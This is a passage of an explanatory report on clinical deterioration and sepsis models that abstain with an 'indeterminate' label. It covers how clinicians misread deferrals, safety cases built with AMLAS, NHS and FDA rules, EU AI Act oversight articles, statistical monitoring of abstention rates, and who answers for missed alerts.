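The researchers offer two explanations. Clinicians may have taken the message to mean that the model had found no sign of the condition, even though they had ticked the box. Or the conditions with a visible prediction may have come to mind more easily as causes, drawing attention away from conditions whose predictions were withheld.

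This should be close to a best case for abstention, because the researchers used the true diagnoses to decide what to withhold, whereas a real model can only estimate which of its predictions are wrong. However, the cases without a model always came first, so fatigue or a change of pace could have affected the comparison with the baseline. The comparison between the two groups with a model does not have this problem, and their omission rates were almost the same.

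Experience with decision-support tools may reduce the omissions that follow deferral. Deferral raised the omission rate over the baseline by 13 points among the 181 clinicians who had never used such a tool and by 2 points among the 78 who had. The researchers did not test whether this difference could be due to chance, and the experienced group also included more doctors and older clinicians.

If ward staff reacted in the same way, fewer windows would be worth a review. With the costs used earlier, review is the best choice for risks between 3.6% and 6.9% if the reviewer misses 31% of deteriorating patients, but only for risks between 4.3% and 5.3% if the reviewer misses 42%. These miss rates come from a different task, so the exact figures would differ on a ward, but the calculation shows that the wording of a message can remove most of the benefit of abstaining.

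A single sepsis score is more like the wildlife task, in which the model either gave one prediction or withheld it. But many hospitals show several scores side by side. If a patient's sepsis score is indeterminate and the general deterioration score next to it is low, a nurse may assume the low score covers sepsis too, much as the clinicians may have favoured the conditions with a visible prediction.

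Sending doubtful cases to an expert helps only if the expert does better than the model on them, as the theory of learning to defer implies. *Statistical uncertainty quantification to augment clinical decision support* (Kang, DeYoung and colleagues, 2021) tested this on 20 overnight sleep recordings. The software assigned each short segment to one of five sleep stages and flagged it if the entropy of the stage probabilities was at least that of an even split between two stages. It flagged between 18% and 81% of each recording. An expert then scored the flagged segments without seeing the software's answer. Kang and colleagues measured agreement with the reference scoring by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

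| Scoring method | Mean kappa over 20 recordings |
|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.55 |
| Expert scores all flagged segments | 0.54 |
| Expert scores only clinically important flagged segments | 0.64 |
| Reference scoring replaces all flagged segments | 0.83 |

The paper's headline improvement of 0.28 comes from the bottom row, which assumes that the expert always agrees with the reference. The real expert improved the scoring of 11 recordings and worsened it for 7, with kappa falling from 0.55 to 0.15 in one of them. Kang and colleagues explain that human scorers also disagree about the segments that confused the software. They added the restriction to clinically important segments after seeing this result, so the 0.09 gain needs confirmation on new recordings.

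The same problem arises on a ward when a patient's record is ambiguous and the reviewer sees only that record. A reviewer at the bedside has information the model lacks, such as the patient's skin colour or confusion. Abstention is therefore more likely to help if it prompts someone to see the patient than if it prompts a doctor to review the chart.

### Giving a reason and a next step

Shashikumar and colleagues support flagging unusual patients by citing an experiment on apartment prices. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), 800 people recruited online estimated prices in New York using a simple model based on the number of bathrooms and the square footage. Two of the apartments had one bedroom and three bathrooms, and one of these was only 350 square feet. The model priced both far too high. Half of the participants saw a warning that this combination of bedrooms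 and bathrooms was unusual and were asked to take it into account.

Participants who saw the warning moved further from the model's inflated prices. Among those who did not see it, people shown how the model calculated its price corrected that price less than people shown only the result. The researchers suggest that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd layout. With the warning, the two groups did not differ significantly.

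This result only partly supports COMPOSER's indeterminate label. Participants were told which feature was unusual and could still see the model's price, while COMPOSER withholds the score and gives no reason. Participants also knew which way to correct, because a third bathroom in a tiny apartment obviously adds less value than the model assumed. A nurse who learns that a patient's combination of results is unusual cannot tell whether the score would have been too high or too low. The experiment also gave warnings only for apartments that really were unusual, so it does not show how people respond after several needless warnings.

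Zhang and colleagues tried a more specific message, naming the test that would make the software's score more certain. They first interviewed five doctors and a nurse about the Epic sepsis alert in their hospital. The clinicians complained that the alert was often wrong, did not help them decide what to do next and came too late, sometimes after they had started treatment. One doctor said that most of them ignored the score. Nurses still had to respond to each alert with a note, or silence it for 15 to 30 minutes, after which it returned.

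The researchers then built a prototype, SepsisLab, around an LSTM. The screen shows the patient's past risk of sepsis as a line, continues it for the coming hours and shades a band around it for uncertainty. Next to the line is a ranked list of up to five laboratory tests. To rank a missing test $i$, the software does the following:

1. It draws 500 plausible results for the test.
2. For each result $k$, it also draws values for everything else that is missing, runs the network many times and records the standard deviation of the predicted risks, $U_{i,k}$.
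3. It averages these standard deviations and subtracts the average from the current one, $U$:

$$\text{expected reduction}_i = U - \frac{1}{500}\sum_{k=1}^{500} U_{i,k}$$

The test expected to reduce uncertainty the most is listed first. A doctor can click on lactate, for example, and see how the line and band would probably change if the result were known.

On stored intensive care records, the LSTM had an AUROC of 0.79 without laboratory results, 0.89 with the 9.6% of results that the method selected, and 0.90 with all of them. These figures probably overstate the benefit on a ward, because the researchers simulated each test by restoring a result they had deleted. They could therefore restore only results of tests that a doctor had ordered, and they did not have to wait for the laboratory.

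All six clinicians liked the suggestions. One doctor said, "you got it, buddy, I will order those labs", and another said that a prompt to repeat a lactate test would certainly help. But the same six people's complaints had shaped the design, and the researchers had found them through colleagues and contacts. Each session lasted about 30 minutes and used ten stored patient records. The study did not measure whether SepsisLab changed anyone's decisions or made them more accurate.

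Like the spread of an ensemble, the ranking does not account for the decision thresholds. If a lactate result would narrow a patient's risk from 60–90% to 70–80%, the best action under the costs used earlier is an immediate alert with or without the result. A white cell count that would narrow another patient's risk from 1–6% to 1–2% reduces the range by less, but it would show that the patient does not need a review. A better list would rank tests by how often their results would move the patient across a threshold.

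### What staff may take "indeterminate" to mean

If a label comes with no instructions, staff have to decide what it means, and they may read it as low risk, as the clinicians in the deferral experiment may have done. In the earlier example of 1,000 patients, the software deferred 100, of whom 23 deteriorated. If staff read every deferral as low risk, the software brings none of the 50 deteriorating patients to their attention. Without abstention, it would have alerted them to 11.

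Staff may instead ignore the label, as the doctors interviewed by Zhang and colleagues ignored the sepsis score. Ignoring it does no harm when the software would otherwise have given no alert, but does harm when the label replaces an alert.

Clinicians may instead treat an "unsure" label as another alert. This is the safest interpretation for the individual patient, but it takes the most time, and COMPOSER rejects too many cases in intensive care for it to be workable there. Developers can avoid this problem by keeping the label off the screen and letting other software handle the doubtful cases, as Shashikumar and colleagues did when they added a language model to COMPOSER.

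A hospital can reduce guesswork about what each kind of label means by writing a response for it, along the lines COMPOSER's developers suggested. A high score on an unfamiliar record could prompt a bedside check within the hour, and a low score with missing data could prompt a new set of vital signs. None of these studies tested whether nurses would follow such rules.

### Number, interval, category or reason

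A screen can show uncertainty in several forms, and they differ in what a nurse can do with them.

| Form | Example | What a nurse can do | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Risk 8%, confidence 60% | Compare the risk with the alert threshold | The confidence has no action attached to it |
| Interval | Risk 8% (2–20%) | Check whether the whole range is on one side of the threshold | A range that crosses the threshold does not settle what to do |
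| Category | Indeterminate | Follow the hospital's rule for the label | Without a rule, it may look like a low score |
| Reason | No lactate for 12 hours | Ask a doctor to order the test | Some causes have no quick remedy |

The study by Rezaeian and colleagues suggests that a confidence number changes how much people trust a model, but more trust is useful only when the model is right. Clinicians can also easily misread the number. A nurse might take "risk 8%, confidence 60%" to mean that there is a 60% chance that the risk is 8%, or a 60% chance that the patient is safe.

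An interval conveys more, and all six clinicians in Zhang and colleagues' study preferred a graph that showed it as a band to a single score. But Zhang and colleagues chose this display partly because earlier research had found that confidence intervals inspire trust, and they acknowledge that other displays lead to more accurate judgements of risk. An interval also leaves out any uncertainty that the method misses, such as uncertainty from a gap in the training data that all the networks in an ensemble share.

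Giving a reason is the only way of showing uncertainty that points directly to a task, and the task has to suit the person who sees it. A nurse can measure a missing breathing rate without help, but may need a doctor to order a lactate test. The reason also has to be the real cause of the uncertainty, which software can check by rerunning the network on plausible lactate values, as described earlier.

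Some reasons for uncertainty don't suggest a particular test. If the patient's record is unlike any in the training data, it is probably most useful to tell staff to judge the patient without the score. A display could combine the forms, for example: "No score since 2 a.m. Last risk 6%. Breathing rate missing: please repeat." This would add text to a crowded screen. A doctor in Zhang and colleagues' study warned against showing too much at once and suggested adding the information step by step.

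### From written cases to a night shift

All of these experiments differ from a ward in ways that could change the results. In most of them, participants judged pictures or written cases. *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* points out that written cases cannot reproduce what a clinician sees in person, such as changes in the skin or unusual responses. This probably makes people depend more on the model than they would at the bedside. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* adds that experiments often offer only two actions, while doctors usually have more. But participants have time to read each message, which a nurse with eight patients may not.

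Trust also depends on how sick the patient is. *Clinician Trust and Human Factors in AI-Enabled Clinical Decision Support* found that, of 57 acute-care clinicians surveyed, 75% would trust AI for stable ward patients but only 47% for deteriorating ones. Early-warning models have to detect deterioration in patients who look stable, so staff may question a model least when a missed deterioration is hardest to see. However, the survey recorded stated trust, which can differ from what clinicians do.

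Nurses receive many of the alerts on a ward, but few of the participants in these studies were nurses. One of the six clinicians who tried SepsisLab was a nurse, and the two experiments on respiratory failure recruited doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026), a more recent pilot study, recruited mainly nurses (59 of 68 participants), but each participant judged 21 written primary care cases.

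None of the experiments on deferral or displayed uncertainty used a live deterioration alert, and none measured patient outcomes. Uncertainty methods have also rarely reached clinicians. A review by Loftus and colleagues found that researchers had seldom used uncertainty estimates to build clinicians' trust.

In the experiments, participants judged each case once, but a ward nurse using a running alert may see the same label for the same patient at 1, 2 and 3 a.m. The nurse may act on it at 1 a.m., find nothing wrong, and then disregard it at 3 a.m., when the patient has started to deteriorate.

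## The safety case for a model that flags its own unreliability

Before a hospital uses a model that can abstain, someone has to work out how the model could harm patients and show that the hospital has dealt with each danger. Engineers in the nuclear, rail and defence industries do this by writing a safety case. *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) defines a safety case as evidence, with a clear argument, that supports a claim about a system's safety in a particular setting.

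### Claim, argument and evidence

A safety case breaks its main claim into smaller claims until evidence can settle each one. Suppose a hospital claims that its model cannot silence an alert from NEWS2, the standard points score. The hospital might argue that the two run as separate programs with no setting linking them. The evidence would be the software design and a test in which staff run the same thousand records with the model on and off and compare the NEWS2 alerts.

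Every claim also has a context, such as adult wards where nurses measure vital signs at least every six hours. If the hospital extends the model to a ward where nurses measure them less often, the argument no longer covers its use there. This is why Paterson and colleagues distinguish safety from performance. An AUROC of 0.90 describes how well a model ranks patients, and a model with that score could be safe on one ward and dangerous on another.

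Researchers at the University of York developed a method for building such cases for machine learning, called AMLAS. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published the first version, and the 2025 paper describes the same method. Applied to an early-warning model, its six stages would be:

1. **Scope.** Define what the model does on the ward and which hazards it could contribute to.
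2. **Requirements.** Turn each hazard into something measurable, such as the largest share of deteriorating patients that the model may score as low risk.
3. **Data.** Show that the records for training and testing represent the ward's patients.
4. **Learning.** Record why the developers chose this type of model and these settings.
5. **Verification.** Test the model on records that played no part in development, with extra weight on difficult but realistic cases.
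6. **Deployment.** Check that the assumptions hold on the hospital's own systems, and keep checking them.

The verification stage works well for hospital wards. Paterson and colleagues use the example of a car that recognises stop signs. They add fog to the pictures until the model fails its requirement, then ask whether the car will encounter fog that thick. A hospital could similarly delete more and more laboratory results from stored records. If the model fails its requirement once 60% of results are missing, and night-time records on the ward usually lack 70%, the safety case cannot cover nights.

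AMLAS mainly covers models trained on labelled examples before use, and Paterson and colleagues exclude large language models. AMLAS would therefore suit COMPOSER's original network better than the later version, which passes uncertain scores to a language model.

### Two sepsis safety studies

*Safety-Driven Design of Machine Learning for Sepsis Treatment* (Jia, Lawton and colleagues, 2021), from the York group, applied this kind of analysis to sepsis treatment. It started from a published model that recommends doses of fluids and vasopressors, the drugs that raise blood pressure. For each step of the treatment process, two safety engineers, an intensive care consultant and two machine-learning engineers asked what would happen if the action were missing, unnecessary, late or incorrect. They left out actions taken too early, because researchers still disagree about whether to give vasopressors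 sooner.

One hazard they found was a sudden change in vasopressor dose, which can cause a stroke or a heart attack. They listed 19 possible causes of such a change, from a kinked line to a doctor who accepts it because the model recommended it. They used the causes inside the model to derive requirements for its inputs, training objective and data.

Jia and colleagues counted the patients for whom the dose would jump by more than 0.75 micrograms per kilogram per minute in a single step. The clinicians' own records contained such a jump for 3% of the 2,160 test patients, while the published model recommended one for 35%. The model's design had appeared to meet the detailed requirements, so evidence of a sound development process did not replace a direct test for the hazard. After Jia and colleagues modified the model, the figure fell to 8%. They required only that such jumps be "close to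 clinician practice", and 8% is still nearly three times the clinicians' rate. Setting a numerical limit before the test avoids having to decide afterwards whether the result is close enough.

Festor, Jia and colleagues applied AMLAS to a related model, the AI Clinician, in *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (2022). They defined four unsafe choices, such as giving almost no treatment to a patient with low blood pressure. Clinicians made one of these choices at 21,489 of 984,269 decision points. The original model would have made 20,079, and a version retrained with a penalty for such choices would have made 18,929.

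The reduction is modest, and the figures come from the model's training data. The definition of "unsafe" is also doubtful. In the low-blood-pressure situation, clinicians made the supposedly unsafe choice 53.7% of the time. Festor and colleagues suggest that the clinicians tolerated low pressure in patients who were otherwise fairly well. Abstention poses the same difficulty, because if a team counts every indeterminate window on a sick patient as a hazard, it will include patients whom a doctor is already treating.

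### The English standards

Hospitals in England already have to work this way for software in general. DCB0129 requires manufacturers of health IT to manage clinical risk, maintain safety documents and appoint a clinical safety officer. DCB0160 makes the organisations that use health IT, such as hospitals, responsible for the risks of using it. NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* lists the current versions as 4.2 and 3.2 respectively, both from 2018. Jia and colleagues note that complying with both standards requires a safety case.

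Health bodies must "have regard to" these versions, which is weaker than a duty to comply. Changes to the law since July 2025 allow stricter duties, and NHS England expects future revisions to use them. A consultation on the revision closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. The manufacturers, care providers and safety officers in NHS England's 11 focus groups all wanted the standards to stay mandatory. But they identified AI governance as a critical gap and monitoring after launch as a weak point, and a model that abstains depends on both.

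### A model case for an early-warning system

The top claim could be that *adding the model to usual care does not raise the risk of missed deterioration*. "Missed" needs a definition that two people reading the same record would apply in the same way. One option is to count deterioration as missed when a patient dies, has a cardiac arrest or goes to intensive care without a clinician having reviewed them in the preceding six hours.

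"Usual care" means that nurses keep measuring vital signs on the same schedule and NEWS2 keeps raising its own alerts. If that continues, the model can do harm only by changing what people do. A nurse might skip a check because the screen shows no warning, or a doctor might answer a needless call and reach another patient late.

Testing the claim directly takes more patients than a hospital has before launch. Suppose usual care misses 20% of deteriorating patients and the hospital wants to rule out a rise of five percentage points. To have an 80% chance of showing this at the usual 5% significance level, it needs about 790 deteriorating patients with the model and 790 without. At the rate Edelson and colleagues measured, 4.6% of admissions, each group needs about 17,000 admissions, and more if the hospital assigns whole wards. The safety case at launch therefore rests on evidence about each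 hazard.

| Hazard | Evidence before launch | Who checks | Fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident error on a deteriorating patient | Patients whom the model called safe in a silent run, compared with NEWS2 | Evaluators outside the developer's team | NEWS2 alerts run whatever the model returns |
| Abstaining mostly on the sickest or on one group | Abstention rates by outcome and patient group, and patients never scored | Hospital analysts and the clinical safety officer | An existing alert stays open until a clinician closes it |
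| Staff take silence for reassurance | Simulated shifts with ward nurses | A specialist in how people use equipment, with senior nurses | The screen shows NEWS2 and the next observation time |
| So many abstentions that staff stop looking | Notices per nurse per shift, and the share that get a response | Ward manager, every week | A central team takes the notices |
| The uncertainty estimate fails together with the prediction | Deliberate faults in stored records | Independent testers with laboratory and IT staff | Simple checks outside the network, then NEWS2 alone |

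The tests on stored records showed that evaluators need to count the patients affected by confident errors, and the acceptance limit should be an absolute number. A hospital could require that, of every 100 deteriorating patients, the model label as safe no more than five whom NEWS2 would have caught. Those five would still get their NEWS2 alert, but a nurse who sees a low risk score from the model beside it may respond more slowly, so the simulated shifts should include such disagreements.

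Abstaining on the sickest patients is most dangerous when it cancels a warning. Suppose a patient's risk is 40% at 1 a.m. and the software abstains at 2 a.m. because a new blood result looks strange. Replacing the 40% with "indeterminate" would remove the alert. The software should keep the alert open and mark the score as an hour old. Abstention rates will always differ between patient groups, so the hospital has to decide in advance how large a difference it will accept. Older patients with several diseases may be harder to score, and abstaining more often for them may then be safer than guessing confidently, provided that somebody sees the patient.

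Simulated shifts test how nurses interpret the model's silence better than a questionnaire does. Nurses would look after imaginary patients on the real screen, including some who are deteriorating while the model rates them indeterminate, and observers would time how long each patient waits for a check. These nurses should be compared with nurses who have no model, because the extra omissions in the experiment on respiratory failure appeared only in that comparison.

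Abstention notices need a limit that staff agree to before launch, such as two per nurse per shift. Above that limit, the software could send a ranked list to a central team instead of interrupting nurses. Shashikumar and colleagues discuss a central "command" arrangement of this kind, in which the algorithm provides a second check alongside normal care. This arrangement costs money because someone has to staff the team at night.

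A safety case may treat the uncertainty estimate as a barrier that catches the model's errors, but the barrier adds little if the same cause breaks both. Suppose the model is badly wrong on 4% of windows and the uncertainty check misses 10% of these errors. If the failures were unrelated, 0.4% of windows would carry an undetected error. Now suppose that a quarter of the errors come from a fault in the laboratory feed that also makes the uncertainty estimate too low. The check misses all of those and 10% of the rest, so undetected errors rise to 1.3% of windows.

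Ulmer and colleagues found that multiplying a measurement by a large factor made networks more certain. Testers should therefore corrupt stored records with wrong units, swapped patients, results that arrive six hours late and a missing laboratory feed, and count how often the software still gives a confident score. The fallback should not share the network's weaknesses, so it can use checks without learned weights, such as a rule that rejects a creatinine value 88 times too high or a count of missing measurements.

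### When the indeterminate rate jumps from 20% to 30%

A safety case describes a model at one moment, but the ward keeps changing. Paterson and colleagues call for online monitoring, which compares the running model with its safety requirements, and offline monitoring, which checks whether the requirements still fit. They illustrate the need for offline monitoring with a prostate cancer system that classified samples correctly but marked too little of the diseased tissue, a hazard missing from the original analysis.

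The rate at which an abstaining model returns "indeterminate" is one of the quickest signals available. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest using its weekly or monthly value to trigger a planned change to the model. Before acting on a rise, the hospital has to know whether it is more than chance.

Take a 30-bed ward where the software scores every patient every hour, which gives 5,040 windows a week. The rate has averaged 20% over the past year, and this week it is 30%. If the windows were independent, the standard error of a weekly rate would be 0.56 percentage points, and the rise would be almost 18 standard errors. But a patient who lacks blood tests at 1 a.m. usually still lacks them at 2 a.m. Yang and colleagues point out that interval estimates must allow for repeated predictions on one patient. With $n$ windows, $m$ windows per patient and a correlation $\rho$ between two windows of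 the same patient, the standard error of a rate $p$ is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}\,\bigl[1 + (m-1)\rho\bigr]}$$

Suppose that 84 patients contributed 60 windows each and that $\rho$ is 0.5. The term in square brackets is then 30.5, so the 5,040 windows carry as much information as 165 independent ones. The standard error becomes 3.1 points and the rise is 3.2 standard errors, which chance would still not easily produce. The difference is so large because a few patients can shift the total. Someone whom the software never scores adds 60 indeterminate windows, 48 more than the average patient, so ten or eleven such people could cause the entire rise.

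| Unit | Windows in the week | Patients | SE if independent | SE with $\rho = 0.5$ | Rise in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 beds | 1,680 | 28 | 0.98 points | 5.4 points | 1.9 |
| 30 beds | 5,040 | 84 | 0.56 points | 3.1 points | 3.2 |
| 300 beds | 50,400 | 840 | 0.18 points | 0.98 points | 10.2 |

In the 10-bed unit, chance alone would produce a rise this large in about one week in 30. At a correlation of 0.8, the rise on the 30-bed ward is only 2.6 standard errors. Comparing this week with last week instead of with a year's average also weakens the evidence, to 2.1 standard errors at a correlation of 0.5, because last week's rate is uncertain too.

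A hospital can avoid guessing the correlation by plotting the past year's weekly rates to see how much they vary. This also captures real fluctuations, such as holiday weeks with fewer blood tests. The limit for action depends on how many wards the hospital watches. With 20 wards and a limit of two standard errors above the average, chance would trigger about 24 investigations a year. With a limit of three, it would trigger one or two.

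Once the rise looks real, the clinical safety officer would first tell the wards and confirm that NEWS2 and the usual observations are running. Analysts would then sort the extra indeterminate windows by cause:

- If most of them lack the same test, the laboratory may have changed a code and the software may no longer recognise the result. The IT team repairs the feed, and the ward uses NEWS2 until it has.
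- If the records are complete but the patients are different, for example because of an influenza wave, the abstentions may be right. The hospital then needs more reviewers, and perhaps later a model that has learned from such patients.
- If nobody finds a cause within a time set in advance, such as three days, the hospital hides the scores but keeps recording them, so that analysts can compare them with what happens to the patients.

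Loosening the rejection test until the rejection rate returns to 20% would be the quickest fix but also the worst, because it would remove the warning that something is wrong without fixing the cause.

Patient outcomes accumulate too slowly to replace the indeterminate rate as a sign that the model has become less reliable. A 30-bed ward has only two or three deteriorating patients a week, so a higher miss rate would take months to show unless the hospital pools data across wards. But a steady indeterminate rate is weak reassurance, because slow changes in the mix of patients can worsen predictions without making any one patient look unusual compared with the training data.

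### What regulators require

In the United States, the first question is whether the software meets the legal definition of a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excluded some software that supports clinicians' decisions from that definition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) interprets the exclusion in *Clinical Decision Support Software*, which it issued on 6 January 2026 and reissued on 29 January.

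The 2022 version said that software excluded from device regulation must not support time-critical decisions, and the new version drops that condition. Hardian Health's *The FDA’s 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* argues that early-warning models are still regulated, because the guidance's examples still treat software that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours as a device. The National Law Review reports that at least one passage still bars time-critical software from the exclusion, possibly by oversight. CITI Program, which trains researchers in regulation, lists sepsis alerts among the functions that remain devices. A model that predicts deterioration within 24 hours is therefore very likely a device, and its abstention rule is part of that device.

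In its January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software, the FDA asks manufacturers to document risks, data, performance in patient subgroups and plans for monitoring after release. Under its December 2024 guidance on predetermined change control plans, a manufacturer can get approval in advance for future changes to a model that might otherwise require a new application. The plan describes the changes, how they will be made and tested, and their benefits and risks.

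For an abstaining model, such a plan might allow the manufacturer to replace the stored comparison patients every quarter with recent ones from the same hospital. It could require that sensitivity stay above a stated level and that abstention not exceed a stated rate in any age group. Shashikumar and colleagues' proposal to use a rising indeterminate rate as a trigger would fit such a plan, because the response is set in advance.

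When Shashikumar and colleagues published COMPOSER in 2021, they noted that no machine-learning sepsis predictor was legally marketed in the United States as a device against which a new one could be compared. In April 2024 the FDA authorised one, the Sepsis ImmunoScore from Prenosis. It is labelled for patients whose clinician already suspects sepsis and has ordered a blood culture, so it is used later than a ward model that runs hourly. It places each patient in one of four risk categories, from low to very high, and has no category for an unreliable result.

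The European Union's AI Act covers the same ground in three articles that apply to high-risk systems, which include AI in medical devices that need outside assessment:

- Article 13, on transparency, requires instructions that state the system's accuracy, the foreseeable circumstances that could make it risky and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups.
- Article 14, on human oversight, requires a design that lets the people in charge understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, and disregard or override its output.
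- Article 15, on accuracy and robustness, requires consistent performance over the system's life and names backup or fail-safe plans as a way to achieve robustness.

As adopted in 2024, the Act was to apply to AI in medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to 2 August 2028 at the latest. None of the three articles sets a maximum abstention rate. A manufacturer could use abstention as evidence of compliance with all three if its instructions state how often the model abstains and for which patients. NEWS2 would be a natural backup under Article 15.

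The British government plans to rely less on one-off approvals of AI devices and to monitor them throughout their use. The National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare published *Recommendations for a future regulatory framework* in September 2026, and the government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to National Health Executive's *Government backs NHS AI regulations as door opens for safe testing*. The official summary, *Independent commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint*, says the commission also wants stronger enforcement powers for the medicines and devices regulator. Under such a regime, a regulator could ask for a model's weekly abstention rates in clinical use, which don't exist when a device is approved before launch.

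### Who answers for an "unsure"

Suppose the model marks a patient as indeterminate at 2 a.m. while the nurse is busy with somebody else, and the patient has a cardiac arrest at 5 a.m. Without the model, nobody would have expected a check at 2 a.m., but now the log contains a warning that the nurse received and did not act on. Critics can fairly object that the notice has moved responsibility to the nurse without providing the time or information needed to meet it.

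Habli, Lawton and Porter (2020), in *Artificial intelligence in health care*, use a sepsis treatment system to illustrate a problem with accountability. Clinicians have less control over an AI system's conclusions than over their own decisions, and less understanding of how the system reached them, yet they are usually held accountable for the result. An abstention seems to return control to clinicians, but a bare "indeterminate" does not help them understand how the system reached that result.

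Defenders of abstention can answer that a model that never abstains puts the same burden on nurses, only less visibly. If the software gives a 3% risk for a patient unlike those in its training data and the nurse relies on it, the nurse will still have to explain why nobody checked. This is a good reason to prefer a warning to a misleading score, but the warning doesn't help a nurse who has no time to act on it.

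On the 30-bed ward, an indeterminate rate of 20% produces 144 notices a day, which take 7.2 hours of nursing time at three minutes each. A rise to 30% adds another 3.6 hours. Merging repeat notices for the same patient would cut this time a great deal, and so would sending notices only when a measurement is overdue. A hospital that does neither and adds no staff gives its nurses a duty they cannot carry out.

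Habli and colleagues argue that developers and safety engineers should be included in assessments of accountability for harm. A safety case can make this concrete, because it records who accepted each hazard and on what evidence. If the hospital accepted 144 notices a day based on a simulation with ten, the investigation after the 5 a.m. arrest should begin with that decision. Article 26 of the AI Act requires an organisation that uses a high-risk system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support.

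Such duties protect the nurse only if the safety case states what the nurse must do in response to each notice. "Repeat the breathing rate by 3 a.m." is a task that a nurse can finish or pass on, and a manager can count how many such tasks go undone. A notice that reads only "Indeterminate" doesn't tell the nurse when they have done enough, so almost any response can look inadequate after a death. If the developer cannot attach a task to an abstention, it may be safer to keep it off the nurse's screen, send it to whoever maintains the model, and use NEWS2 to decide when to call a doctor.
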